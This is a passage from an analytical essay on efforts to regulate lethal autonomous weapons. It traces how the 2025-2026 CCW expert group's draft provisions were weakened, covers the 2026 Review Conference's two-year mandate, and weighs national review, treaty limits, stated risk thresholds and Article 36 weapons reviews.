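- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These resemble the operating constraints and functional limits in earlier sections. The draft gives no numbers, so each government would decide for itself how small an area or how short a search is enough.

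Elsewhere the draft calls for states to conduct legal reviews, including reviews of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. It also calls for testing with realistic simulations.

### What changed by September 2026

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts from June, July and 3 September before the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The final report omits several of the more specific provisions in earlier drafts.

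| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Use only against military objects | Gone by July 2026 |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Deleted by 3 September |
| Changes that a weapon makes to its mission parameters | Not without human intervention, if significant | Among the points France found missing from the final report |
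| Modified weapons | Review if the changes are significant | Also on France's list |
| Predictable and reliable functions | No such requirement | In the July draft and still in the draft of 3 September, though disputed |

The restriction to military objects was probably the most concrete limit in the text. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC interprets this as covering only objects that are military by nature, whose status does not change during a mission, and asks the group to restore the restriction.

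In a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that he removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons because of a dispute over one word. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He suggested that a future negotiation could return to the paragraph. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but were still willing to work with the text.

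The draft of 3 September kept a requirement for predictability and reliability, with some added clarification, although some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in the law of armed conflict. This requirement could do more against unforeseen failures than the other provisions in the table. Unlike a rule about targets, which helps against one type of error, it requires a government to show that it understands the weapon as a whole.

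The group adopted the report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final version "significantly watered down". Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States had sought flexibility in the text, including on human judgment. A week later, delegates discussed the result at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France said the report contained clear prohibitions and measures to reduce risk, but that experts still had to work on the technical features of tests and on the missing points in the table. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on human judgment and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at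 the last minute.

The group did make progress on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on the last day that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. A weapon that chooses for itself among a class of targets, such as tanks, fits the description, but one that attacks a particular formation that the attack's planners selected may not. The US directive makes almost the same distinction, since it does not accept a model of tank as a "specific target group". This agreement is useful because a manufacturer cannot avoid the description by calling a weapon semi-autonomous while leaving its autonomous mode in the software.

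### Two more years

The Review Conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November 2026. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", as its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

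Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal treaty negotiations but did not get consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, pointing to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

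Both descriptions are fair. The new mandate is the first to aim at an actual instrument, but the countries that oppose binding rules can still block them in 2028. The group also starts from a weaker text than it had in December 2025.

### The case for existing law and national review

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to new treaty rules. Their best argument is that the law of armed conflict already applies to every weapon, including those not yet invented. It prohibits indiscriminate attacks and attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and it requires precautions. An attack with an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can control is therefore already unlawful. A treaty about one technology could also become outdated within a few years. A national review can examine a particular weapon in detail, using secret test data that no government would show to an international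 body.

New restrictions could also lead to deaths. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 American white paper that says automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and less risky for civilians. If soldiers were firing rockets from a civilian lorry, for example, a rule that lets autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature would forbid using a small munition that recognises the launcher. The commander might use artillery instead, which could easily kill more people nearby.

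At the September meeting, the United States wanted more work on how existing law applies to these weapons and on when modified systems need a new review. It also wanted states to share their practices voluntarily. Russia said that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

This position depends heavily on national reviews being strict, but the same government writes the standard, applies it and can waive it. The order to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days shows how quickly a national standard can change. A treaty is slower to adapt, but that also makes it harder for a government to loosen the rules during a war.

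### The case for binding limits

The ICRC and many governments want a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Existing law requires the person who activates a weapon to judge whether its attacks will be lawful. It does not specify how large an area or how long a search makes that judgment impossible, so two careful commanders could reach very different answers.

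Fixed limits also reduce the harm from failures nobody foresaw. A general duty to take care gives less protection, because a commander can guard only against problems that somebody has noticed.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations. Soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, and a sensor may not detect this. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Its proposed ban covers any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Such a ban would leave little room for argument about how well a weapon's classifier works.

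A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the countries most likely to use these weapons have not agreed to such limits. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, since a software update can let a weapon act without waiting for an operator. Still, a treaty could influence manufacturers and allies of the states that stay out, and it would give the members' own lawyers a clear reason to refuse a weapon.

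### The case for a stated level of risk

Another approach is to accept that some unintended engagements will happen and decide openly how many are tolerable. The US directive comes close to this when it calls for "acceptable levels" of risk. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets no threshold itself.

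A numerical limit on errors is useful because people can debate it and testers can compare it with evidence. Suppose artillery hits the wrong target in two of every 1,000 missions of one type. A government might allow an autonomous weapon to take over those missions if testers can show, with 95% confidence, that it hits the wrong target less than once in 1,000 missions, which takes about 3,000 trials without a wrong hit. This seems better than requiring perfect safety, which no weapon meets, or "sufficient confidence", which can mean almost anything.

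A limit on the rate of wrongful attacks per mission does not limit the total, however. If commanders use artillery for 1,000 such missions a year, the expected number of wrongful attacks is two. If the new weapon is so cheap and easy to use that they send it on 50,000 missions, the expected number is 50, even though each mission is half as likely to result in a wrongful attack. A government that sets such a limit should therefore also monitor the number of missions.

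An average failure rate cannot make a particular attack lawful. Lawfulness depends on how the expected civilian harm in each attack compares with the military advantage, so a risk that is acceptable when attacking a missile launcher may be excessive when attacking a parked lorry. The rate also holds only under the tested conditions. A stated level of risk therefore makes sense as a minimum condition for fielding a weapon, but not as permission to use it anywhere.

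### How much must be foreseen

These positions differ most over what someone must know in advance for the use of a weapon to be lawful. The draft's phrase "anticipated and limited" leaves this open. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians, already prohibits attacks whose effects cannot be limited as it requires. The draft adds "anticipated" but refers to what existing law requires. The United States can therefore read the phrase as a restatement of current law, while the ICRC can read it as a ban on unpredictable weapons.

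There are at least three ways to read it.

| What somebody must be able to foresee | Weapons that would pass |
|---|---|
| Every way in which the weapon could fail | None, including artillery |
| The worst harm that a failure could plausibly cause | Weapons with tight limits on area, time and number of attacks |
| The average harm | Weapons with a good record in similar conditions |

The top row cannot be right, because it would prohibit nearly all weapons. It also goes beyond the draft, which refers to effects, not failures. A munition with one small warhead over an empty desert may have a fault that nobody understands, but its users can still foresee that the worst result is a single explosion far from any civilian.

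The other two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose weapon A kills one civilian in one mission out of ten, and weapon B kills 100 civilians in one mission out of 1,000. Both kill an average of 0.1 civilians per mission, so they are equally acceptable if only average harm counts. But weapon B's failure is far worse, and testers are much less likely to have seen it. In 300 trials of each weapon, testers would almost certainly see weapon A fail, but there is a 74% chance they would never see weapon B fail.

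It seems best to require both an estimate of average harm and limits on the worst case. Commanders need the estimate to weigh harm against military advantage, and they need the limits because the estimate may be wrong. The less anyone knows about how a weapon fails, the tighter those limits should be. This would let a force use a poorly understood weapon over open sea but not near a town, without requiring anyone to list every possible failure.

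The United States could probably accept this as a description of good practice, but it would want commanders to choose the limits for each attack. The ICRC would want a treaty to fix some of those limits in advance. They disagree mostly about whom to trust, and more test data will not resolve that.

### What weapons reviews can do

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but the directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and another before fielding. Türkiye, which has not joined either, said on the record in September that it would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued that the draft's provisions on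 reviews and testing should become part of a binding treaty.

Reviewers can decide when a weapon's test record stops being relevant, even though they cannot approve each future attack. For example, they might approve a munition for use against tanks over desert, for half an hour, within an area of 10 km² and with one version of the software. Commanders who wanted to use it over farmland would have to submit new evidence. The words "in some or all circumstances" in Article 36 already point towards this kind of conditional approval, which is more useful than a single yes or no for the weapon.

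Modified weapons are the hardest to review. If a force updates its software every month and each review takes six weeks, the reviewers will never catch up. They could approve some kinds of change in advance, such as a stricter confidence threshold, and examine only the others. The December draft asked for a review when a change has a "significant impact" on targeting or expected effects, but engineers may not recognise such a change. An engineer might compress the camera images more to save bandwidth and consider the change trivial, but it could alter the score of every object the weapon detects. It would be safer to rerun a standard set of tests after every update and reopen the legal review if the results change.

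Reviewers can also ask which failures testers found, how many appeared only once, and which conditions they never tried, since a pass rate doesn't include these details. They can make approval expire after a fixed period, or suspend it after any new type of failure until someone has explained the failure. The December draft has a narrower rule, which requires states to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the law. If a munition attacks a tree in an empty field, the attack probably breaks no law, so this rule would not require an investigation, even though the same fault could cause a later attack on a person.
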